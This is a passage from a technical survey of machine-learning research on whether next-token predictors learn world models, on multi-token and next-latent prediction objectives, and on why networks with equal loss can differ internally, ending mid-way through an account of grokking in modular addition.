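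To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's reading of one square changed. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 wrong moves, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features.

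These networks nevertheless don't represent all squares of the board equally well. At any moment, only some squares affect which moves are legal next. Rofin and colleagues trained their own Othello network, then repeated the same training run. During the repeat, they split each update by the source of its gradient and measured how far each part moved the representation of a square towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and larger positive numbers mean more movement towards that form.

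| Source of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (the next prediction) | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Learning to predict the next move creates no clear pressure to represent squares that don't affect that move. The network learns to represent these squares mostly through circuit sharing and partly through pre-caching. The combined training pressure is about half as strong as it is for squares that do affect the next move, and probes decode the irrelevant squares less accurately.

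This would explain a finding in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a network trained on Othello moves to output the whole board. The boards it produced often contained mistakes, yet frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The researchers also fine-tuned networks on small datasets that gave each board a random label, then checked how the networks labeled new games. All five architectures tended to treat different boards as alike if they had the same legal moves.

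### The geometry of beliefs

An Othello player can see the whole board, so the belief state in Othello is just the board. Shai, Marzen and colleagues studied processes whose state remains uncertain. They trained small transformers on sequences from processes they had designed, so they could calculate the correct belief for every input. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that Mess3 produces form a fractal inside it. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, also appeared on inputs not used to fit the map, and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

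Mess3's next-token probabilities already preserve the arrangement of its beliefs, so it does not test the gap in the argument. A process that does test it emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. This process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. In a network trained on it, distances between true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for 31%. The network therefore kept distinctions that mattered only for predicting later tokens. It spread them over several layers, and the last layer, which only has to produce the next token, did not represent them well.

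The belief update rule processes a sequence one token at a time, whereas attention combines all earlier positions at once. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how transformers trained on Mess3 work around this difference. Attention adds up weighted contributions from the earlier tokens, each a step within the belief triangle. These sums form a fractal that differs markedly from the true one, and the correct geometry appears only at the final layer.

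A belief about the real world would be impossibly large if it listed every combination of circumstances. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transformers avoid this by splitting beliefs into parts. The training data came from five independent processes with three-dimensional hidden states, and each token encoded the outputs of all five. A joint belief over every combination of states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10 and lose no information, because the processes are independent. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations, and larger networks with room for the joint belief gave similar results.

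Some tokens were then replaced with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are noise, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and separate beliefs no longer predict as well as a joint one. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. With heavier noise they later expanded into more dimensions, which lowered the loss. Recurrent networks also tended to represent the beliefs separately, though less cleanly when the networks were wide. In these experiments each process's belief corresponds one-to-one with its next output, so the results show how networks arrange beliefs but not whether networks keep more information than they need to predict the next token.

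### The same loss without a separate map

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares how different architectures represent the same hidden state. A walker moves up, down, left or right on a grid and must reach a fixed endpoint after exactly 20 steps. The network receives up to the first eight steps and predicts the next one. In one version the walker returns to its starting point, in another it ends at one of two points, and in a third it returns while avoiding obstacles. In every version, the walker's position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict the rest of the walk.

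Transformers calculated the walker's position in their first attention layer. Each of the four moves had its own direction in the activations, with opposite moves pointing opposite ways, and attention averaged them evenly. After t steps, this average is the walker's displacement divided by t. Its two coordinates and the logarithm of t explained 86–99% of the variance in the activations at that stage. The maps were very similar across versions of the task, with a CKA of 0.95–0.97 among the well-trained networks. Similarity dropped sharply in the next part of each network, which turned the shared map into predictions for its own version of the task.

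The obstacles provide a test like the one with three bits. At three points on the grid, obstacles block the way left and right, so the walker goes up or down with equal probability. The longer-term futures differ because only one of the three points is the endpoint. The transformers' coordinates kept the three points apart. Training need not have rewarded the distinction for this to happen, since averaging the moves produces the position anyway.

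Sixty recurrent networks reached about the same loss, apart from a small shortfall in the smallest ones on the obstacle task. Probes could read the position and time from their hidden states, as the argument for recurrent networks predicts. But the three coordinates explained only 48–79% of the variance in those states, and the map was not separate from everything else at any stage. Good prediction led both architectures to track the walker's position, but only the transformers represented it as a separate map. The contexts are only eight steps long, and the paper does not test either kind of network on unfamiliar walks.

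### Orbits without Newton

The most prominent evidence against world models comes from a study of planetary motion. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of new orbits accounted for over 99.99% of the variance in the true positions (R² > 0.9999). They reasoned that a model organised around Newton's laws should also easily learn to predict the gravitational force on each planet, but the transformer did poorly when they fine-tuned it on this task.

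The researchers also searched for formulas that would reproduce the model's force predictions. Newton's law makes force proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. That model had some advantage, because a light planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass, so a record of positions may not contain everything the force formula needs.

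*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the training set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained with cross-entropy, which treats a neighbouring bin as no nearer to the right answer than a distant one. Each bin also started with a random embedding, so the network had to learn from data which bins were close together. In the published model, a linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate from its embedding with an R² of only 0.86. When the probe was used to reconstruct a circular orbit, the orbit broke up into four blurred clumps, so the network was unlikely to obtain accurate distances from these embeddings.

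Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates, using squared error and adding noise to the inputs so that small mistakes would not build up. When both methods were well tuned, training on coordinates predicted orbits better than using bins. The networks' representations depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force.

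Newtonian mechanics suggests why. For a short time step Δt, a planet at position r moves to approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/‖r(t)‖³ Δt²,

where G is the gravitational constant and M the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's existing motion, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network with two positions already has the first two terms and needs only the last. A network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it, which also averages out noise, and the longer contexts did give more accurate predictions. The version of the network that computed forces was therefore the worse predictor.

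The reply does not overturn the original result, because Liu and colleagues used simpler data, with a single sun of fixed mass, and probed activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested what their model learned from further training. But the reply shows that the dispute is partly about what counts as a world model. An ellipse and the planet's position on it determine the rest of the orbit, so they form a good belief state. Newton's law is more useful only in situations that the training data do not contain, such as a planet being pushed off its path, so the loss does not measure its advantage.

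### Rules that a planner can use

A stricter test is whether a trained network yields rules that another program can use to plan. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) applies this test using STRIPS, a standard notation for planning problems. A STRIPS state is a set of true facts, and each action has facts that it requires, adds and deletes. For example, stacking block A on block B requires that the gripper holds A and that nothing is on B. The networks learned from action sequences to predict whether each action was possible at that point.

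To extract the rules, the researchers queried the trained network for the facts that held after each action, then recorded which facts regularly held before the action and which changed with it. They did this in five domains, including stacking blocks, sliding-tile puzzles and delivering packages. Standard transformers classified almost all of their training sequences correctly, but only 24–58% of the test sequences, which were up to four times as long. Yet rules extracted from the same networks using the shorter sequences let an ordinary planning program solve 98–100% of new problems. The networks had learned enough for the rules to be extracted, but could not apply them reliably over long sequences.

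A transformer with a different form of attention, which favours the most recent relevant action, classified at least 95% of the longer sequences correctly in every domain. This form of attention suits the task because whether a fact holds depends on the last action that changed it. Another design had the structure of STRIPS rules built into its weights, but it was harder to train and did worse overall.

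Unlike ordinary text, the training data included impossible actions labelled as such and special actions that set or tested individual facts, so the networks did not have to discover which facts make up the world.

### What the loss forces, permits and leaves out

A network that minimizes the next-token loss gives the right next-token probabilities at every position. To do this, a recurrent network must keep every distinction that later predictions will need in its hidden state. A transformer must only be able to recover that information when a prediction requires it. Experiments show transformers computing some of it earlier, which results from how gradients flow and weights are shared.

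The loss permits many internal arrangements of the same information. Shai, Marzen and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. The linear geometry in their own networks therefore comes from training, and probes alone do not show that the networks compute with it. The Othello interventions are stronger evidence that a network computes with what it represents.

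Two models that make the same predictions on the training data have the same loss, so the loss does not distinguish a model that has learned the law of gravity from one that has learned only that orbits are ellipses. Natural language adds another difficulty. The processes in the belief-state experiments have a handful of hidden states, whereas a full belief about the source of a real text would need far more dimensions than any network has. Shai, Marzen and colleagues expect language models to represent such beliefs in compressed form, if at all. Compression must discard some distinctions, and because the loss is an average, discarding those that rarely affect the next word raises it least.

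## Training a model to predict further ahead

Developers who want a model to prepare for later tokens can include those tokens in the loss. Next-token prediction scores one prediction at each position t:

L_next = −Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ).

Multi-token prediction adds K further predictions from the same position:

L_multi = L_next − (λ/K) Σₖ Σₜ log pₖ(xₜ₊₁₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ).

Here k runs from 1 to K, pₖ comes from an extra output head, and λ sets the weight of the extra terms. In the simplest design, all the heads read the same hidden vector, so that vector receives gradients from every prediction. Developers can discard the extra heads after training and generate text one token at a time as usual.

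In principle, the extra loss terms are redundant. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model with correct next-token probabilities also has correct probabilities for all later tokens. The extra terms can still matter if next-token training doesn't produce such a model.

### The star graph and its shortcut

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a simple task on which next-token training fails. The task uses a star graph, in which several separate paths lead outwards from a central start node. The model receives the graph's edges in random order, then the start node and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path between them. Only the first step involves a choice, because every later node has a single edge leading outwards. The path is easy to find by following the edges back from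 the goal.

During training, the model is given the correct earlier nodes of the path before each prediction, even if it would have predicted different ones. This practice, called teacher forcing, allows a shortcut. Given the correct first node after the start, the model can find the next by looking for the edge that begins there, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

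With the shortcut, only the first step has to be learned from the goal, and that step is hard to learn alone. If the backward route takes l lookups and the model could use any of c operations for each, there are c^l combinations. A single wrong lookup usually gives the wrong first node, so the loss doesn't reward partial progress. Errors at later positions could in principle train the model to work out the path early, as in the pre-caching experiments, but teacher forcing makes that unnecessary.

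Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data. On new graphs of the same shape with d paths, accuracy was about 1/d, the same as guessing the first step at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed its path to the end, which confirms that they had learned the shortcut.

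Two changes to training support this diagnosis. Models learned the task when they were trained to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal. Replacing the correct earlier nodes in the input with dummy tokens also removes the shortcut. Some models then solved the easier graphs, learning the nodes nearest the goal first, but in most cases the models could not even fit the training data.

In the star graph, the model fails because it has not learned which path to choose. The familiar objection that small errors accumulate as a model generates text describes a different failure. If each token has a 1% chance of error, a 200-token answer contains a mistake about 87% of the time, but a program that checks and backtracks might repair it.

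### Adding later tokens to the loss

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers on star graphs with two paths of five nodes each. Models trained to predict two tokens at a time reached 100% accuracy with 0.5 million training examples, while models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% however much data they had. At test time, both kinds of model generated one token at a time.

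The extra head has to predict a node before the input reveals the one preceding it, so it can't use the simple shortcut. To test whether this explains the whole gain, Huang and colleagues replaced the star with a binary tree, in which the path branches at every intermediate node. The previous node no longer determines the next one, so the shortcut is gone for both objectives. Next-token models now began to learn, and they improved with more data and parameters. Multi-token models still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited, so the shortcut accounts for only part of the difference. Comparisons at the largest scales are less informative, because there are finitely many trees of this size and a large enough network may memorise them.

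Huang and colleagues also used two puzzles that require a model to plan its answer before writing the first token. In 3-SAT, the model assigns true or false to seven variables to satisfy 45 logical clauses. In Countdown, it combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Tokens predicted | 3-SAT | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.40 | 60.27 |
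| 2 | 28.17 | 60.36 |
| 3 | 69.50 | 63.20 |
| 4 | 63.10 | 62.09 |
| 5 | 82.83 | 62.75 |
| 6 | 82.00 | 63.17 |
| 7 | 87.47 | 64.93 |

The benefit depends heavily on the task. Training a model to predict seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy by 77 points on 3-SAT but by fewer than five on Countdown.

### Working backward from the goal

To find the mechanism, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on graphs with two paths of three nodes. One of their examples has this input:

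| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The first eight positions list the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. Position 9 contains the goal, 0, and position 10 the start, 3. The correct path is 3, 6, 0, so the hard prediction is 6. The two-token model makes it as follows:

1. In the first layer, position 10 attends to the position before it and picks up the goal, 0. Position 4, which holds the 0 in the edge 6→0, also attends to the position before it and picks up 6.
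2. In the second layer, position 10 uses the goal to find the matching 0 at position 4, and copies the 6 that position 4 picked up.

Position 9 also contains a 0, but the second layer learns to ignore it.

The extra head makes this circuit learnable because, in the simplified model, it reads the first layer's output directly. Its target at position 10 is the token two steps ahead, which is the goal. The probability it gives to a node is the total attention on positions that contain that node. Before training, each of the ten positions gets attention of 0.1, so the goal has a probability of P = 0.2 from positions 4 and 9. With s for the attention on a position, the gradient on that position's attention score is

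−s(1 − P)/P if it contains the goal, and s otherwise.

This gives −0.4 for positions 4 and 9 and 0.1 for the rest, so gradient descent moves attention towards the two copies of the goal. In other graphs, the copy in the edge list is somewhere else, but the other copy is always at position 9. Averaged over many graphs, gradient descent therefore increases attention to position 9 by far the most.

The gradient of the next-token loss reaches the first layer only through the second layer, which initially averages over all positions. The target is the intermediate node, which never appears at position 9, where the goal is. Attending to the goal therefore lowers the probability of the right answer early in training, and Huang and colleagues prove that the first gradient steps move attention away from it. The network could represent the backward circuit under either loss, but next-token training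 starts by suppressing the first half of that circuit.

Once the first layer attends to the goal, the next-token loss can train the second layer to match the goal with its copy in the edge list. The proof treats these stages separately, with the first layer frozen before the second is trained. The idealised circuit is also incomplete, because after producing 6 it would predict 6 again instead of 0. The proof covers only three-node paths, where the goal is the second token ahead. In the five-node experiment, the goal was more than two tokens ahead at the first choice, so the two-token loss did not cover it there, and the model's success must have a further explanation.

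Attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer are consistent with the theory. On graphs with five paths, a model that predicted three tokens reached 100% accuracy. When it chose the first step, its third and fourth layers attended mainly to the goal. The next-token model scored 97% on training graphs but only 20% on new ones, and it attended mainly to the start. Huang and colleagues averaged these patterns over many examples but did not report interventions on them, so the evidence for the circuit in the larger model is indirect.

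Models trained to predict only the next token can also show signs of backward reasoning. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained next-token and multi-token models on graphs with two correct paths and a decoy. They compressed the models' activations into discrete codes and measured how much the prompt's codes revealed about the codes for each later prediction. On short paths, the prompt's activations in both kinds of model held more information about the second intermediate node than the first, as expected if the models worked back from the goal. Multi-token models were more accurate on long paths (0.85 compared with 0.60) but slightly less accurate on short ones (0.88 compared with 0.92). Across all their tasks, the researchers found no consistent internal difference between the two kinds of model.

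Planning can also depend on a fixed graph that the model has to store in its weights. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* whether a model that has seen paths from A to B and from B to C can plan a path from A to C. In their simplified transformer, the logit for a candidate next node k is the sum of two learned scores. The first records whether the current node has an edge to k, and the second records whether k leads to the target. With next-token training, the model learns the second score only for pairs of nodes that appear together in a training path.

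A second-token loss can fill in missing pairs by teaching the model connections that no training path contained. Suppose node k has an edge to m, and m lies on a path to the target. If the model gives m too little probability two steps ahead, the gradient raises the score for k leading to the target, because k leads to m. The same update can also raise the score for an edge from the current node to k, even if no such edge exists. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the benefit outweighed the harm from these false edges.

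### Predicting the next hidden state

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* proposes NextLat, which trains a model to predict its own next hidden vector instead of more tokens. A small additional network g receives the current hidden vector hₜ and the next token xₜ₊₁, and predicts hₜ₊₁. The objective is

L = L_next + λ_h D(hₜ₊₁, g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)) + λ_KL KL(qₜ₊₁ ‖ q̂ₜ₊₁).

D measures the error in the predicted vector, growing quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones. The last term measures how much q̂, the token probabilities computed from the predicted vector, differs from q, those computed from the real vector. As in joint-embedding prediction, a stop-gradient on the target guards against representation collapse.

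The purpose is to make each hidden vector a belief state, meaning that it contains all the information needed to predict the rest of the text. This holds if hₜ gives the right probabilities for the next token, and hₜ together with that token gives hₜ₊₁, because the same two steps can then be repeated to the end of the text. Next-token training alone does not require a transformer's hidden vectors to be belief states. The guarantee applies when training fully achieves both conditions, and predicting one step ahead is enough.

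NextLat solved close to 100% of star graphs in three settings: two paths of ten nodes, five paths of five, and seven paths of seven. Multi-token prediction failed in at least one of them, even though it looked far enough ahead to reach the goal. The models trained on 200,000 graphs, whereas Huang and colleagues used 0.5 to 1 million for their successful multi-token runs, so NextLat's advantage may be that it needs less data. One possible reason is that a hidden vector encodes probabilities for every possible next token, while a token label records only the one that occurred.

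Results on a different version of Countdown also suggest that multi-token prediction can nearly match NextLat when both predict more steps ahead. Next-token training reached 33.1% accuracy. With one step of extra prediction, NextLat reached 54.8% and multi-token prediction 39.2%. With eight steps, NextLat reached 58.7% and multi-token prediction 57.3%.

The objectives also changed how compactly models represented a map. In an experiment on taxi routes through Manhattan, the next-token model's hidden vectors used about 160 effective dimensions, compared with 58 for multi-token prediction and 53 for NextLat, even though every model's top prediction was always a legal turn on familiar kinds of route. When the researchers forced random detours, the next-token model completed 85% of trips with legal turns, and the other two completed 95%. Joint token prediction also predicts several future tokens,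 but it used 216 dimensions, so looking ahead does not always make representations compact.

Another experiment tested whether training a model to predict further ahead makes it worse at predicting the next token. The researchers trained models on short children's stories, froze them, and fitted linear probes to predict tokens from one to 20 positions ahead. Probes on models trained with multi-token prediction, joint token prediction or a third token-based method were clearly worse at predicting the next token than probes on an ordinary model. Probes on a model trained with NextLat matched the ordinary model's on the next token and did best at long range.

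### Speed and quality in language models

In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to larger language models. Their 13-billion-parameter models solved 12% more problems on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 17% more on another, MBPP, than comparable next-token models. The benefit grew with model size. Models that predicted four tokens could also generate text up to three times faster.

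The speed comes from speculative decoding. The extra heads draft several tokens with little compute, and the full model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, then continues from there. With the standard acceptance rule, the output follows the same probabilities as ordinary generation, so a poor draft wastes time but doesn't make the output worse.

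NextLat can draft more tokens than it learned to predict at once, because the small network can run repeatedly on its own predictions. The table compares models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better. Accuracy is an average over language benchmarks. The speed-up is for generating Wikipedia text, using the draft length that works best for NextLat.

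| Objective | Extra steps | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) | Generation speed-up | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0 | 10.52 | 58.82 | 1.00 | 3.09 |
| Multi-token | 1 | 10.90 | 58.73 | 1.38 | 2.80 |
| Multi-token | 2 | 11.00 | 58.69 | 1.68 | 2.58 |
| NextLat | 1 | 10.83 | 58.79 | 2.68 | 3.09 |
| NextLat | 2 | 10.88 | 59.21 | 3.21 | 2.79 |

At this scale, NextLat also weakened next-token prediction, though less than multi-token prediction did. The differences in accuracy are small. The clearest gain is in generation speed, which reached 3.3 times the ordinary speed on some text.

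*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* reports that adding three extra heads raised perplexity by 4.9% in a model with 167 million parameters and by 3.0% in one with 1.2 billion. With the extra heads, the larger model also processed 21% fewer tokens per second during training. After further training on code, it solved 31.7% of HumanEval problems within 16 attempts, compared with 28.9% for the next-token model. It scored 0.9 points higher than the next-token model on one mathematics benchmark and 1.6 points lower on another.

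The paper traces part of the cost to noise in the gradient. Let p be an extra head's probabilities for a later token, and q the probabilities that the main head gives for the same token once it has read the text up to that point. Let x be the actual token, written as a list with a single 1. The extra head's error splits into two parts:

p − x = (p − q) + (q − x).

For example, take three possible tokens with p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The first part is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) whichever token occurs. The second part is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) if the first token occurs and (0.8, −0.9, 0.1) if the second does, so it varies with the token even when q is exactly right. In the experiments, the second part made up about 80% of the extra gradient reaching the shared layers, and moving the hidden vector along it raised the next-token loss.

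The proposed fix, Soft-MTP, removes the second part from the updates to the extra heads and shared layers, while the output layer still learns from the actual tokens. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, it reduced perplexity from 10.89 to 10.74, compared with 10.57 for next-token training. It also preserved more of the output layer's structure. The layer used about 496 effective dimensions under next-token training, 131 under multi-token prediction and 437 under Soft-MTP.

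DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from China released in 2024, brought multi-token prediction to frontier model training. Models that use it in 2026 include DeepSeek-V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. DeepSeek's version predicts the extra tokens in sequence and gives each step the embedding of the correct preceding token. In a star graph, that could allow the model to use the shortcut again. Huang and colleagues used parallel heads and left the sequential design to future work, so their results may not apply to these models.

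Developers who mainly want faster generation have options that take less compute. *AdaMTP* (2026) describes methods that add prediction heads to a finished model using a fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. In *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026), Goel, Gagrani and colleagues draft later tokens from ordinary next-token models without changing any weights. They append placeholder tokens to the input and read predictions from them, which works because these models already hold some usable information about later tokens.

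DeepSeek dropped multi-token prediction from the pretraining of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in 2026, and instead trained a drafting network afterwards. It is still unclear how well such drafters work on a base model that never learned to predict further ahead. A drafter added to a frozen model leaves that model's representations unchanged, so it cannot provide the planning gains seen in the graph experiments.

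## Why equal loss does not mean equal internals

Training models to predict further ahead changed how they represented a Manhattan street map, even though all of them already made legal turns. Networks trained on the same objective can also reach the same loss with different internals, as transformers and recurrent networks did on grid walks. For very small networks, researchers can work out every possible solution and then study what determines which one a network learns.

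### The same outputs from different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, did this for a network with two layers and no activation function. Its hidden representation is h = W₁x and its output is

ŷ = W₂W₁x.

Take any invertible matrix Q, multiply the first layer's weights by it and the second layer's weights by its inverse. The output does not change, because

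(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁.

The hidden representation becomes Qh, and the matrix Q can stretch and skew it in almost any way. Braun and colleagues chose weights that solved a small task perfectly and also made the hidden vectors of its items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

For example, suppose a two-layer network only has to copy the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). If neither layer changes its input, the hidden vectors are also (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a second network, the hidden layer maps the inputs to (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the output layer reverses the change. The two networks give identical outputs for every input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. Yet the cosine similarity between the hidden vectors is 0 in the first network and 0.8 in the second.

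Small errors in the weights do tell them apart. Add independent noise Ξ₁ and Ξ₂ to the two layers, with variance σ² for each weight. If the network was exactly right before, its error on input x is now

W₂Ξ₁x + Ξ₂W₁x + Ξ₂Ξ₁x,

and the average squared error is

σ²‖x‖²‖W₂‖² + σ²N‖W₁x‖² + a constant,

where N is the number of outputs. Noise therefore does more damage when the output weights or the hidden vectors are long. In the copying example, the squared lengths of the output weights and hidden vectors add up to 4 for the first network and 7.56 for the second. A little noise raises the second network's loss almost twice as much.

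Braun and colleagues prove that in the solutions most robust to weight noise, the training data completely determine the similarity matrix of the hidden vectors. These vectors can still rotate or reflect as a group, but their arrangement relative to one another is fixed. In a task that placed items in a hierarchy, items close together in the hierarchy had similar representations in these solutions. Robustness to input noise and accuracy on new data do not constrain the representation in this way, because both depend only on the overall function, W₂W₁, and not on how that function is split between the two layers.

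These proofs cover linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found similar behavior in a network with 1,024 ReLU units trained on handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also made changes that preserve the output exactly, such as adding units with no outgoing weights. Adding noise to the weights harmed these enlarged networks more than the originals.

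The analysis describes which solutions exist, regardless of the training method. In practice, people do not usually add noise to the weights deliberately, but weight decay has a similar effect. In the linear network, the data also determine the similarity matrix of the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, though this matrix can differ from the one that results from noise.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

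*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's entire output, and each hidden unit's activations across the pixels form a picture too.

One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the images they liked and a program varied the weights and wiring of the networks that made them. Nobody had set out to draw a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network into ordinary layers, then trained the same architecture from new random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the image, and the resulting skull looks the same as the original.

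In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight can open the skull's mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, the two halves become symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing any one weight distorts the picture without altering a recognisable part. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's version a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity separately in several places, and entangled because features that should be independent change together.

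The difference remained when Kumar and colleagues examined the main directions of variation in each layer and when they moved the weights in random directions. They ran these checks because the disorder might have been an artefact of looking at individual units, and rotating the activations could reveal a tidier arrangement. The difference also remained in a trained network that used only ReLU.

The comparison favours the bred network because Picbreeder's users chose among variants generation after generation, so a network with useful variants had more chances to survive. The trained network had one target image, and its loss did not score variants. Training on many different skulls might encourage more shared structure. The paper presents its argument as a hypothesis. It studies three pictures in detail, but its evidence from language models is much weaker. For example, GPT-3 correctly added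 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. The model may have had separate mechanisms for adding different objects, but the answers alone are not enough to establish that.

### The widest margin

When several solutions have the same loss, the training method may determine which one the network reaches. Its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias. The best-known proof concerns a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, trained on two classes that a flat boundary can separate. Without weight decay, its weights keep growing after it classifies every training example correctly, because larger logits still lower the cross-entropy. Only the direction of the weights affects which class it predicts.

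Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent turns the weights towards the boundary with the widest margin, the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. To state the result compactly, flip the sign of every input in the second class, so that a correct score w·xₙ is always positive. After t steps, the weights are approximately

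w(t) ≈ ŵ log t,

where ŵ is the shortest vector for which ŵ·xₙ ≥ 1 on every example. The loss contains no term for the margin. The preference arises because the gradient from an example shrinks exponentially as its score grows, so the examples nearest the boundary soon supply almost all of it.

A case with two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 2), has an exact solution. The shortest vector that scores at least 1 on both is (1, 0.5), so w₂/w₁ should approach 0.5. With the loss exp(−w·x) summed over the examples, very small steps and a start at zero, the weights after training time t are

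w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t).

| Training time | Loss | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.115 | 2.40 | 1.86 | 0.774 |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 | 6.91 | 4.15 | 0.600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 13.82 | 7.60 | 0.550 |

Between the last two rows, the loss falls a thousandfold but the ratio's distance from 0.5 only halves. A classifier can therefore keep improving long after it has stopped making training errors and its loss has become tiny. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that the direction matters for new data because standard theory guarantees that classifiers with large margins generalise well.

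The bias comes from gradient descent as much as from the loss. Soudry and colleagues note that switching to another optimiser, such as Adam, changes the direction the weights approach. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so weights with small gradients still move. The theorem also describes only the decision boundary, not the hidden layers that produce it in a deep network.

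### Grokking: from memorising to calculating

Researchers can watch one internal solution replace another in networks trained on modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using cross-entropy with strong weight decay. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

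Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network adds. For a few frequencies ω = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it does the following:

1. The embeddings represent the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of ωa and ωb, which places each number on a circle.
2. The attention and later hidden units multiply these values and combine the products to get the sine and cosine of ω(a + b), using identities such as cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).
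3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a logit made up of terms cos(ω(a + b − c)), added over the frequencies.

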